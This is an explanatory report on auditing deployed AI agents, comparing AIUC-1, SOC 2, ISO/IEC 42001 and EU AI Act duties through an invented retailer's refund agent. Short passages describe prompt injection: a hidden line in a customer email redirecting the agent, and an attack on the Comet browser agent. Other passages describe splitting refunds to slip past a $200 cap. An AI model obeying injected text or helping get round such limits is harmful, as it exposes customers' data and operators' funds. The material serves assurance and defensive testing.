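# Audit standards and assurance practices for deployed AI agent software

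## What it means to audit an AI agent

An AI agent is software in which a language model plans steps and carries them out through other programs, with limited human supervision. Companies use agents to answer customers, fill in web forms, write code and update business records. Auditing an agent means examining evidence about what it does and how the organisations behind it control it, so that people who did not build it can decide how far to rely on it. Auditors have done this for company accounts for a century or more, and much of their vocabulary also applies to agents. Deciding exactly what to examine is harder, because an agent's parts usually belong to several companies and some change without notice.

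### The parts of an agent

Definitions of "agent" vary. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) starts from ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard on AI terminology, which describes an automated entity that senses its surroundings, responds to them and acts towards goals. Even a thermostat nearly fits that description, so the degree of agency matters. A procurement agent that matches invoices and raises exceptions with no approval in between ranks high on the paper's scale, while a classifier that scores applications for a human decider ranks low. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, uses a more practical test. Its inclusion criteria require, among other things, that the software can reliably make three or more tool calls on its own (a tool call is a request to another program,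 such as sending an email) and can change things in the world as well as provide information.

For audit purposes a list of parts is more useful than a definition. Take an invented retailer whose support agent reads orders, issues refunds of up to $200, sends email and handles 200,000 conversations a month. A software company, the vendor, built the agent and sold it to the retailer, which runs it as the operator. The language model underneath comes from a third company, the model developer. The agent then consists of:

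- the model, which reads the conversation and proposes the next step;
- the instructions, standing text from the vendor and the retailer that sets out the refund policy;
- the tools, here order lookup, refunds and email;
- the credentials, which determine whose orders those tools can open;
- the memory, meaning whatever carries over from one step or conversation to the next;
- the approval steps, where the software stops until a person agrees.

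If the $200 refund limit exists only as a sentence in the agent's instructions, the model will usually follow it, but some customer will eventually find wording that gets a larger refund. If the refund service itself rejects any call above $200, the limit holds for each refund regardless of wording, but a customer could still get $300 through two $150 refunds on the same order. Preventing that requires the service to count earlier refunds too. All three versions of the agent could run on the same model with the same test scores, so the retailer could not tell from even a thorough safety report on that model which version it had bought.

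Staufer and colleagues warn that documents covering only the model can give regulators and buyers false assurance, because safety-relevant behaviour also depends on planning, tools, memory and policies. Audits should therefore cover the whole configuration. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term abstraction error for drawing a conclusion about a whole system after examining one component in isolation. The mistake is common. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a count by Rismani and colleagues in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% the full system. It also describes a published audit of skin-cancer classification systems that reported only model-level figures such as sensitivity.

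Many failures occur where parts of a system connect with each other or with people. In the refund agent, order data passes into the model, and the model's output passes into the refund tool. The finished agent interacts with the retailer's customers and staff. The vendor's product also connects to the developer's general-purpose model, and auditors seem to examine this connection least. Davis and colleagues found that model providers and the companies building on their models rarely worked together to trace the whole supply chain.

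Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that builds on another company's AI model or system is fully credible only if someone has also audited that model or system. The retailer's auditor will rarely be able to do that, and has to say so in the report.

### How agents differ from ordinary software

Unlike a conventional refund program, an AI agent may handle the same order differently each time it receives it. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next fragments of text, and the software around it usually picks among them with some randomness, so identical requests can produce different wording and sometimes different tool calls. Passing a test once is therefore weak evidence that the agent will handle the same request correctly again. Suppose the refund agent mishandles one conversation in 1,000, independently of the others. A run of 100 test conversations would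 then show no faults about 90% of the time (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905). In production, the same rate would mean 200 mishandled conversations a month, and up to $40,000 in losses if each ended in one wrong refund at the limit.

Text can also redirect an agent. Most software keeps commands separate from data, and programmers treat any leak between them as a bug, but a language model receives both as text. A customer's email might contain a line, invisible on screen, telling the agent to forward the order history to another address, and the model may treat that line as an instruction. This attack is called prompt injection, and it has happened in real products. In 2025, security researchers got Perplexity's Comet, an agent that operates a web browser, to treat malicious web page content as commands, and other attacks used crafted links to extract data from connected services (Staufer et al.).

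The model developer can also update, restrict or withdraw a model while the vendor and the retailer change nothing. Davis and colleagues describe how Belo, an Argentine financial technology start-up, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning. The loss disrupted more than 60 accounts, and the company's only recourse was an online form. A model substitution that goes unnoticed may be worse for an auditor, since the service keeps running and nobody has a reason to check. Brundage and colleagues say that an audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, as models, surrounding software and user behaviour change.

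The last difference is how errors cause harm. A chatbot's wrong answer usually causes harm when a person acts on it, whereas the refund agent's mistake has already sent the money and the email. Staufer and colleagues found that Comet and one other browser agent gave users no easy way to step in once a task had begun, and that four of the 30 products in their survey ran autonomously with no documented means of stopping them. Reviewing transcripts afterward is still worthwhile, but for an agent with payment rights, the controls that act before the tool call matter most.

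### The structure of an assurance engagement

Assurance is an independent party's conclusion, based on evidence, that a statement meets stated criteria. Accountants divide an assurance engagement into standard elements, which apply fairly easily to the refund agent.

| Element | Meaning | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | The organisation that answers for the matter under examination | The retailer for how it runs the agent, the vendor for the software |
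| Practitioner | The independent professional who examines and concludes | An audit firm with no stake in the agent |
| User of the report | Whoever will rely on the conclusion | The retailer's insurer |
| Subject matter | What the practitioner examines | Refunds by one named configuration, January to June |
| Criteria | The written requirements for judging it | At most $200 per order, paid only to the customer who placed the order |
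| Evidence | Records, tests and observations that bear on the criteria | Payment and order records, tool settings, test results |
| Conclusion | The practitioner's written finding | Refunds in the period met the criteria in all material respects |

Most of the difficulty is in the criteria. A practitioner can check whether an agent refunds "at most $200 per order", but not whether it "handles refunds responsibly". Writing down the specific limit also forces the retailer to decide whether it meant per order, per refund or per customer. A practitioner can do impeccable work against weak criteria, so the user of the report has to read the criteria before the conclusion.

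Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that the logs and traces behind an auditor's opinion usually come from the system being audited, and that the agent, its provider or its host could have altered them. A payment processor's ledger is therefore better evidence of what a refund agent paid out than the agent's own account.

The responsible party can also be hard to identify. Staufer and colleagues examine HubSpot's Breeze, a platform on which businesses build their own agents. They conclude that the finished agent is a joint product, because the platform company cannot foresee every use and the business cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. If the retailer alone signs the statement about its refund agent, the auditor can examine only what the retailer knows or has a contractual right to obtain.

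Practitioners offer two levels of confidence, called limited and reasonable assurance. For limited assurance, they mostly ask questions, read documents and look for unusual figures, then report that nothing came to their attention to suggest the statement is wrong. For reasonable assurance, they gather enough evidence to give a positive opinion that the statement is correct in all material respects. With the refund agent, limited assurance might involve interviewing the support team and comparing monthly refund totals. Reasonable assurance might involve matching refunds to orders across the whole period and confirming that the refund service rejects a request for $201.

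Reasonable assurance is still not a guarantee. Brundage and colleagues use the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public believes an audit promises and the narrower task auditors take on. They also propose a separate scale of four AI Assurance Levels, on which a higher level means the auditor takes less on trust. They designed it for companies that train the most capable models and explicitly exclude companies that only deploy them, so a retailer could not simply ask for one of those levels.

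### Audit, certification, evaluation, adversarial testing and monitoring

People use these words loosely, and vendors have some reason to. An evaluation measures something, such as the share of 500 scripted refund requests that an agent handles correctly. The result might be 97%, but the evaluation doesn't establish whether 97% is good enough. In an adversarial test, someone tries to make the agent fail, for instance by attempting to extract a $500 refund. If the testers fail, the retailer has learned only that those people did not succeed with the methods and time they had.

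An audit may draw on both, but it adds criteria, a systematic process and a conclusion for which someone is accountable. Certification results in a fixed-term certificate that a product or an organisation meets a standard. It matters a great deal whether the certificate covers the product or only the organisation, because a well-run vendor can still ship a badly configured agent. Monitoring means watching the agent after the assessment. Brundage and colleagues describe its purpose as detecting changes that might invalidate earlier audit conclusions. An operator should monitor its own agent, but this does not amount to independent assurance.

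According to Davis and colleagues, a traditional audit of a complex system requires independent external auditors, a traceable process that follows a standard or certification framework, and evidence at the same level as the fault, so that a system-level fault gets a system-level test. They compared the published AI audits they had collected with these requirements and concluded that most looked more like evaluations.

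### How much independent checking takes place

The review began with 4,259 documents and ended with 58 that made the interaction between parts of a system central to the audit. Of those, 65.5% conceptualised or proposed an approach rather than applying an existing one. More than half named no explicit auditor role, nearly three quarters relied on an internal approach, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. Under 30% concerned general-purpose or generative systems. The search dates from November 2024 and drew mainly on academic databases, so it will have missed commercial work and everything published since. The review is good evidence that researchers had not settled on a method, but weaker evidence of what audit firms do today.

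The best source on products already on the market is *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which records 45 items of information about each of 30 agents as of 31 December 2025. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. They found no disclosed results from internal safety testing for 25 of the agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23. They could document third-party testing for only three: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and OpenAI's Codex. Four products had a safety document specific to the agent. Greater autonomy did not reliably bring greater disclosure. Of the 13 agents that operated at the highest levels of autonomy, only four had any disclosed safety evaluation of the agent itself, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*.

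These figures measure what companies disclosed, and a company may test thoroughly but publish nothing. The Index used public information and whatever companies sent in reply. It also excluded agents built for a single domain, so a retailer's refund agent would not appear in it. Still, a buyer without privileged access can see about as much as the researchers could. Such a buyer will more easily find general security and compliance paperwork, which most of the 30 products had. HubSpot's Breeze is typical. It held several compliance attestations and had undergone a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in), but HubSpot published neither the method nor the results.

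Operators do somewhat more checking of their own. ACA Group and the National Society of Compliance Professionals surveyed 261 compliance and risk professionals at financial firms (*Most firms use human review of AI outputs*, 2026). About 60% said their firms had people review AI outputs on an ongoing basis, and 38% said their firms had a formal programme to test or validate them. Although 81% thought their oversight matched the risk, only 51% were confident they could produce documentation of it at short notice. The survey covered AI in general, and fewer than one in four firms were even experimenting with agents. Many of the firms were small, and ACA sells compliance services.

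The pattern looks similar outside finance, though the evidence has similar drawbacks. Schellman (2026), an audit firm that sells AI certification, surveyed 525 professionals in the United States. 46% said their organisations already had agents in production and 74% believed they could pass an AI compliance audit today, but only 27% called their governance programme fully mature. The American Arbitration Association's *Most Organizations Have AI Governance; Few Say It Works in Practice* (2026) covers a survey of 500 senior leaders in the United States and Canada. Only 22% were very confident that they could produce evidence of their governance decisions if a regulator or auditor asked for it.

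## Choosing among the certificates and reports available for agents

A retailer shopping for a support agent will seldom find published test results for it, but most vendors can provide a certificate or an auditor's report. An AIUC-1 certificate covers a particular agent, a SOC 2 report covers the controls around a service, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation manages AI. Any of these can be accurate and still not address the retailer's main worry, that the agent might pay refunds it shouldn't or show one customer's orders to another.

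### AIUC-1: a certificate for the agent

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched the AIUC-1 standard in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had raised $15 million to build insurance, auditing and certification for businesses that adopt agents. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, helped to develop the standard. Sensiba (2026), one of the few accounting firms accredited to audit against AIUC-1, calls it the first assurance standard for AI agents. Sensiba also says that more than 250 security executives from large companies back it and that AIUC updates it every quarter. Those executives are also potential buyers, so the standard probably reflects companies' concerns better than those of their customers, such as someone whose valid refund request an agent rejects.

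Schellman's *What is AIUC-1* (2026) describes six domains. For the refund agent, they mean roughly the following:

- data and privacy: access controls and safeguards against leaks, so that a customer cannot get the agent to read out someone else's order;
- security: adversarial testing, monitoring and safeguards against prompt injection;
- safety: outside testing for harmful outputs, and human review of flagged ones;
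- reliability: tests for hallucinations (confident false statements, such as an invented returns policy) and for unauthorised tool calls, such as a refund above the limit;
- accountability: named owners, formal approvals, plans for AI failures and checks on suppliers;
- society: guardrails against cyberattacks, other misuse and threats to national security.

Unauthorised tool calls are a central risk for the retailer's support agent, while national security is barely relevant. Requirement D004, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*, obliges a company to appoint outside experts to evaluate tool calls at least every three months. The experts look for unauthorised actions, access to restricted information and decisions beyond the system's intended scope. The company should have a report of this testing and records of the assessors' qualifications and independence.

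That report is more useful to the retailer than the certificate. D004 is worded generally, so a vendor might satisfy it with tests that never involve split refunds. The report should show whether the tests included them.

A company seeking certification first decides which agents to include. Schellman says organisations with several agents typically start with the riskiest. AIUC then looks for gaps in the company's policies and safeguards, helps the company to close them and runs its technical tests. A full audit follows. Schellman says the whole process takes four to eight weeks for most organisations. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from a company that sells a customer-service agent, gives a range of four to ten weeks.

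Schellman, the first auditor AIUC authorised, collects the audit evidence and reports on it, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate (Schellman, 2026). AIUC also helps clients prepare and decides whether their agents pass, and this combination of roles raises questions about its independence.

Auditors describe their roles in AIUC-1 differently. Sensiba says the auditor reviews production code, configuration and logs. BSI is the British standards body and also sells audits. Its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes an "Operational Controls Audit" of governance, policies, processes and controls. The two firms may do much the same work in practice, but a buyer should ask whether the audit covers the production configuration, because only that shows whether the refund service enforces the limit in the written policy. BSI's title could also mislead a hurried buyer into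 thinking that BSI runs a separate scheme, when its audit is one part of AIUC-1.

The technical tests involve thousands of adversarial scenarios covering prompt injection, data leakage, unsafe tool calls and similar failures. Schellman says the scenarios come from real incidents. According to Fin, the certificate lasts 12 months but stays valid only if testing takes place at least every three months. The refund agent would handle about 600,000 conversations between two rounds of testing, and even a round with no failures would be limited evidence about them.

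The certificate gives only a yes-or-no result, so a buyer needs the underlying report to learn how often and how badly the agent failed. Because AIUC revises the standard each quarter, two certificates from the same year may rest on different requirements. The largest gap is that the tests cover the vendor's standard version, before the retailer adds its own refund policy, connects its order database and chooses which credentials the agent holds.

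Publicity about the scheme can obscure this. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software for audit firms, announced its certificate with a quote from AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani, who claimed that auditors can now certify agents as "safe to deploy". A certificate for a vendor's product cannot support that claim. AIUC was more careful in comments to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. For material or high-risk uses, it recommended an assurance conclusion specific to each deployment. It also said the rules need not prescribe any particular certification framework, although it sells one itself.

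AIUC-1 is also very new. Fieldguide described itself as the first certified platform in audit and advisory, and BlackLine made a similar claim for financial operations in November 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). Vendors can still be first in such broad categories, so a buyer who insists on the certificate will have few suppliers to choose from. Zeltser, a security executive who has written about compliance schemes for years, says that a new certification takes several cycles to settle, as auditors compete and buyers ask better questions. He puts AIUC-1 at the start of that process.

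### SOC 2: a report on the controls around a service

A SOC 2 report contains a licensed accounting firm's opinion on a service company's controls. The firm judges the controls against the Trust Services Criteria, published by the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the US accountants' professional body. The vendor receives an attestation report rather than a certificate, although people often use the phrase "SOC 2 certified". The report may run to dozens of pages, and much of the useful information is in the detail.

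The vendor first describes its system and chooses the categories that the auditor will examine. Security is always included, and the vendor can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The vendor then identifies the controls it believes meet the criteria, and its management signs a statement that they do. The auditor tests the controls and gives an opinion. A qualified opinion means that the auditor found a serious problem with part of the statement.

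For a Type 1 report, the auditor assesses whether the vendor had suitable controls in place on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether those controls worked over a period, often three to 12 months. Suppose the vendor's refund service is meant to reject any call above $200. For a Type 1 report dated 30 June, the auditor might inspect the setting and confirm that it would block a refund of $201. For a Type 2 report covering January to June, the auditor might also examine each change to the setting, check who approved it and look for refunds above the limit. If an engineer had switched the limit off for three weeks in March, the auditor would miss it in the June inspection but should find it in the six-month examination.

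A buyer can have a clean Type 2 report and still know very little about the agent, partly because of the categories the report covers. A report on security alone deals mainly with unauthorised access and similar threats. Vendors often leave out the processing integrity category, which covers whether processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised, and is much more relevant to whether refunds are correct.

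The system description can also leave the agent out. A vendor might have a SOC 2 report for its help-desk product, then add an agent to the product after the audit period ended. The sales team can still truthfully say the company has a report. Whether the auditor looked at the agent depends on the system boundary the vendor drew, and a buyer has to read the description to find that boundary.

A report may also leave out controls that suppliers or customers operate. A vendor may exclude the model developer's controls from the examination, as long as the report makes the exclusion clear. Reports also list controls that the customer must operate for the vendor's controls to work, such as removing access when an employee leaves. If the retailer never reads that list, it may not be operating those controls.

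A SOC 2 auditor also has no general duty to attack the agent. The auditor tests the controls the vendor has identified, and a vendor can meet the security criteria without a control against hidden instructions in customers' emails. The evidence might include a penetration test, but many such tests concentrate on networks and web applications and may not cover whether a customer could talk the agent into a refund.

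### The proposed changes to SOC 2

Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* explains that the current SOC 2 criteria date from 2017, with revised guidance from 2022. That guidance predates the current generation of agents. In October 2026, the AICPA published a draft revision. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the draft would reorganise the criteria, merge overlapping ones and add points of focus on AI. The new points cover AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning (corrupting a model's training data), disclosure of AI-generated outputs, management of training data and the risks of automated decisions.

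Prompt manipulation and automated decisions bear directly on the refund agent, but the new points of focus on AI would not be separate requirements. Points of focus help vendors and auditors consider whether controls meet a criterion, and a vendor need not have a control for each one. A future SOC 2 report could therefore satisfy the new criteria without including the kind of tool-call testing that D004 requires.

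The AICPA is accepting comments on the draft criteria until 15 January 2027. If it approves them, they will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, although vendors may adopt them earlier. A retailer choosing an agent now should expect reports under the existing criteria for at least another year and should ask separately about AI controls.

*AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that the AICPA also wants to revise the rules for how a vendor describes its system. This second draft may matter as much as the first. The description determines what the auditor examines, so clearer rules about models, tools and outside suppliers would help buyers more than additional general guidance on AI. Bright Defense, which writes for companies preparing for SOC 2, also expects separate proposals on attestation work to draw more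 attention to whether evidence is complete and reliable. It warns that the final requirements may differ from the draft.

Audit firms are already preparing for AI to appear in several parts of an examination. KPMG mentions its use in delivering services, operating controls, developing software, monitoring, and suppliers' own products. Using AI to operate a control deserves particular care. For example, if the vendor uses a second language model to review refunds proposed by the first, the auditor needs evidence that the second model catches bad refunds, not just a diagram that includes it.

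### The combined SOC 2 and AIUC-1 offering

In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that they called the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes it as a combination of two existing schemes, SOC 2 and AIUC-1, for AI agents.

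It makes sense to combine a SOC 2 Type 2 report with AIUC's testing. The SOC 2 auditor examines controls across a whole period but may never try to manipulate the agent, which AIUC does, though only at intervals. With both, a buyer could learn, for example, that an agent's refund limit worked from January to June and that testers failed to get round it in March and June.

A buyer can rely on a SOC 2 report and an AIUC-1 certificate together only if both cover the same agent. A vendor could have a SOC 2 report on its main platform and an AIUC-1 certificate for a different product hosted elsewhere, and present them together. The buyer should compare the product names, dates and system boundaries in both documents. It should also check whether the accountant's opinion covers the AIUC-1 requirements or only the Trust Services Criteria, because otherwise it may credit the accountant with work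 that AIUC did.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 42006

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to direct its AI work. The organisation must define the system's scope, assess AI risks and their effects on people, choose controls, run internal audits and correct problems. It must also record which of the standard's listed controls it applies and explain why it leaves others out.

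A certification auditor first reviews the documents and then looks for evidence that staff follow them. The auditor might pick a change that the refund agent's vendor made to the refund process, ask for the risk assessment and check that the right manager approved it. If the records are in order, the vendor can conform to the standard even if the manager approved a poor design. The auditor has checked that the vendor makes such decisions in a controlled way, but the certificate does not establish whether the agent respects the $200 limit.

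Certificates normally last three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year. A vendor can add new agents in that time without having each one examined, as long as its management system covers them. That is reasonable for a standard about organisations, but a vendor's website can therefore show a two-year-old certificate beside an agent launched last week.

Schellman, which sells audits against both standards, describes ISO/IEC 42001 as an organisation-wide foundation and AIUC-1 as the more detailed examination of a particular use. It suggests that companies with mature AI governance start with ISO/IEC 42001, and that companies with stronger technical safeguards but less formal governance start with AIUC-1. This advice suits a vendor planning its compliance work, but a retailer buying one agent should start with whichever evidence concerns that agent.

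ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, applies to the bodies that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. It adds AI-specific requirements, including on auditors' competence and audit time, to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. The certification body also needs accreditation from an organisation that checks its work, such as the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) in the United States. Schellman says it was the first certification body that ANAB accredited for ISO/IEC 42001.

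Accreditation matters because any consultancy can issue a document that looks like an ISO certificate. A buyer should look for the accreditation body's mark and confirm the certificate in that body's register or with the certification body.

AIUC itself accredits the auditors for AIUC-1. Sensiba received provisional accreditation in the summer of 2026 and then audited Cresta, an AI platform for customer service, while AIUC observed. Observing an auditor at work is a sensible test of competence, and accreditation bodies for ISO schemes do it too. But AIUC also owns the standard, tests the product and issues the certificate, which those bodies do not usually do.

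### Control lists and risk lists

The Cloud Security Alliance publishes the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of controls for AI services, with separate guidance for auditing companies in each role. The refund agent's vendor would be an application provider, and the model developer would be a model provider. This division suits agents well because each question goes to the company that can answer it.

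The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* include an independent assessment at least once a year. Auditors start by collecting existing documents, such as SOC 2 reports, and checking whether they cover AI-specific risks. They also look for separate security audits of the cloud hosting and for records of adversarial or penetration testing. The Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* direct auditors to different records, including signed, version-controlled assurance policies that cover automated model updates, retraining and outside software libraries. The retailer should ask about model updates in particular.

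STAR for AI, the Alliance's related assurance programme, has a public registry. A company can complete a self-assessment questionnaire or support its entry with outside certification. A listing therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an independent auditor examined the company, and a buyer has to check its level.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, has produced a list of the top ten risks for agentic applications. They include hijacking an agent's goals, misusing its tools and abusing its identity or privileges. The list has no pass mark, and OWASP does not certify agents against it. If a vendor claims to be "OWASP compliant", a buyer should infer only that somebody has considered those risks. The retailer can still use the list by turning its entries into tests. To check for privilege abuse, for example, a tester could ask the agent for an order that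 belongs to another account.

### What each document supports

| Scheme or document | Object examined | Author of the criteria | Who tests | How often | What a buyer may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | A named agent or agent system | AIUC, with outside contributors | AIUC tests the agent; an accredited auditor reviews controls | 12-month certificate; technical tests at least every three months | The agent in scope met the requirements in force at the time |
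| SOC 2 Type 1 | Controls in the vendor's described system | AICPA; the vendor chooses its controls | A licensed accounting firm | One date | The vendor had suitable controls in place on that date, subject to any exceptions |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | The same controls, over a period | AICPA; the vendor chooses its controls | A licensed accounting firm | Usually a new report each year | The controls worked during that period, subject to any exceptions |
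| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's AI management system | International standards committee | A certification body | Three-year certificate; surveillance at least yearly | The organisation manages AI through a process that meets the standard |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | A body that certifies AI management systems | International standards committee | An accreditation body | Periodic reassessment | The certification body is competent to issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates |
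| STAR for AI | A provider's AI controls | Cloud Security Alliance | The provider or an outside body, according to level | Varies by level | At the lowest level, only that the provider has answered the questions |
| OWASP agentic list | Nothing; it is a catalogue | OWASP contributors | Nobody, unless a company arranges its own tests | Not applicable | Nothing about a particular agent |

### A choice for the refund agent

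The retailer should require a SOC 2 Type 2 report that covers security and processing integrity and includes the agent in its system description. It should prefer a vendor that also holds a current AIUC-1 certificate for the same product. It should not insist on ISO/IEC 42001 certification.

The retailer should require a SOC 2 report first, even though AIUC-1 deals most directly with agents, because the report provides evidence that the retailer cannot produce itself. The retailer can run the agent in a test account, send it hostile emails and hire specialists to try to extract improper refunds, but it cannot enter the vendor's offices and inspect six months of access records and software changes. SOC 2 reports are also much easier to find, so requiring one still leaves a choice of suppliers.

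AIUC-1 is still quite useful because its testers are practised in attacking agents and return every quarter, which a retailer with a small security team may not manage on its own. If two vendors offer similar products and only one has the certificate, the retailer should favour that vendor, as long as the tool-call report covers refunds, email and access to orders. If neither has it, the retailer can commission a test similar to D004 and require in the contract that it be repeated every quarter.

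An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is a welcome sign that the vendor makes decisions about AI in an orderly way, but its connection to the payment is too indirect to justify excluding a supplier that lacks one. It would matter more if the retailer planned to buy ten agents from the same vendor over several years, because the quality of the vendor's general process would then affect agents it has not yet built.

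Before signing, the retailer should read the documents with a few specific questions in mind:

1. Does the SOC 2 system description name the agent, and did the auditor note any exceptions in the controls around refunds or customer data?
2. Which controls must the retailer operate itself, and who on its staff will do so?
3. Did the report exclude the model developer, and what other evidence is there about that company?
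4. Does the AIUC-1 certificate cover the version on sale, and when did the latest quarterly test take place?
5. Did the testers try refunds above $200, repeated smaller refunds and requests for another customer's order?

Neither document will cover the retailer's own configuration, so the retailer should test its refund limits with its own settings before launch. If its insurer wants an independent conclusion about the finished deployment, the retailer can ask an accounting firm for a separate attestation against those specific criteria. That attestation would be narrow and probably less impressive to website visitors than a certificate, but it would be the most relevant document for the insurer, who would bear the cost of wrong refunds.

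## Checking what laws and government guidance require

A retailer must follow the laws that apply to its agent, whichever certificates it asks a vendor for. Much of what governments and standards bodies published about AI agents in 2026 is not binding, so the retailer needs to know whom each document binds, from what date, and whether it requires an outside audit. The requirements are usually lighter than the headlines suggest. Even the European Union's detailed AI Act lets most vendors of high-risk systems assess their own products, and its duties for those systems do not begin until December 2027.

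### When an agent falls under the EU AI Act

The AI Act applies to companies that put an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based, and to companies outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU. It therefore covers a US retailer whose support agent answers customers in France. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act as amended in July 2026, contains the definitions that determine each company's duties. A company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, like the refund agent's vendor, is a "provider". The retailer is a "deployer" because it uses the system under its own authority. The Act uses "operator" for every company in the chain, including importers. A retailer that commissions its own agent and launches it under its own brand is also a provider and has more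 duties.

The EU AI Act's heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU law already requires an independent body to assess, such as many medical devices. It is also high-risk if it is used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring, education or biometric identification.

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents, and acting autonomously does not by itself make software high-risk. Autonomy matters indirectly, because when the European Commission adds uses to Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, it must consider how independently the systems act and how easily people can reverse the results.

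The refund agent belongs to neither group. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July to narrow the product group. It excludes software that only assists users, automates tasks or makes a service more efficient, unless its failure would endanger people. A lift maker's agent would be in the product group if it controlled the brakes, but not if it only booked maintenance visits.

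A system used for a listed purpose can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task. An agent that sorts job applications by file type might qualify, but no agent that profiles the applicants can. The vendor makes this judgement itself, but it must write down its reasons before selling the system, register the system and show the reasons to the authorities if they ask.

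### A mandate that leaves its scope to the employer

New York City's law on hiring tools shows the danger of letting companies decide whether a rule covers them. Since 2023, the city has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. As written, the law is stricter than the AI Act, which does not require an outside audit for most hiring systems.

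The city's law covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it, and the city's rules define that phrase narrowly. Suppose a tool ranks 1,000 applicants and a recruiter reads the top 50 applications. The employer might conclude that the recruiter makes every decision and the tool needs no audit, even though the tool has in effect rejected 950 people. The employer doesn't have to file that conclusion with anyone, so an outsider who finds no audit on its website can't tell whether the employer broke the law, uses no such tool or decided that its tool was exempt.

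The EU's approach is better on this point because a vendor that claims the exemption has to register and keep a record of its reasons, so an authority can find the claim and challenge it. But if no authority examines these claims, the register would not protect applicants much better than New York's empty web pages do.

### What vendors and operators of high-risk agents must do

If a recruitment company used an agent to read applications, rank candidates and email the ones it rejected, the agent would almost certainly be high-risk, because hiring is a listed use.

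Under the EU AI Act, the vendor of a hiring agent must test it before release against metrics and probability thresholds fixed in advance. The vendor must also state the agent's accuracy in the instructions and protect it against hostile inputs. The Act sets no figure for any of these requirements. One vendor could decide that wrongly rejecting 2% of qualified candidates is acceptable and another could choose 10%, but both would have to justify the figure as appropriate to the agent's purpose. European standards bodies are supposed to supply more detail, but they are late.

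The agent must also be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The vendor and the recruitment company must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the agent's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. A candidate rejected in January who complains in August might find that the log no longer exists. If the vendor hosts the agent, the recruitment company may control none of the logs, so it should secure access to them in the contract.

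The Act lists specific log fields for remote biometric identification but leaves what logs must contain fairly open for other uses. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, notes that the logging article does not specify which records would settle a given claim about an agent. A company could keep lawful logs and still be unable to prove that a person approved each rejection.

The vendor and the recruitment company share the duty of human oversight. The vendor has to design the agent so that people can monitor it, override it and stop it safely with a stop button or similar control. The recruitment company must assign people with the competence, training and authority to do so. Some current products would need changes, including the four in Staufer and colleagues' survey that had no documented way to stop them.

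The Act ties the amount of oversight to the risk, the agent's autonomy and its setting, so nobody has to read everything the agent does. Doing so would often be impractical anyway. The refund agent handles 200,000 conversations a month, and spending two minutes on each would take about 6,700 hours, or roughly 42 full-time staff. The Act also requires vendors to help overseers stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, which many of those 42 people would soon develop.

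The recruitment company must also follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the agent and tell candidates that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. If it has reason to think the agent endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the vendor and the authorities without undue delay.

### Most vendors assess themselves

Before selling a high-risk system, a vendor must complete a conformity assessment, which is meant to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including hiring and credit scoring, the Act prescribes "internal control", in which the vendor examines its own documentation and quality system with no outside body involved. The vendor then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. The mark on a hiring agent will therefore be the vendor's own claim,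 although many buyers will assume that an outside body carried out the assessment.

Among the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric systems may need an assessment by a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has approved. Their vendors need this assessment unless the vendors have fully applied the relevant European standards or common specifications. For regulated products such as medical devices, existing product law sets the procedure, which often involves a notified body. The July amendments clarified that adding AI to such a product does not by itself require the manufacturer to use a notified body.

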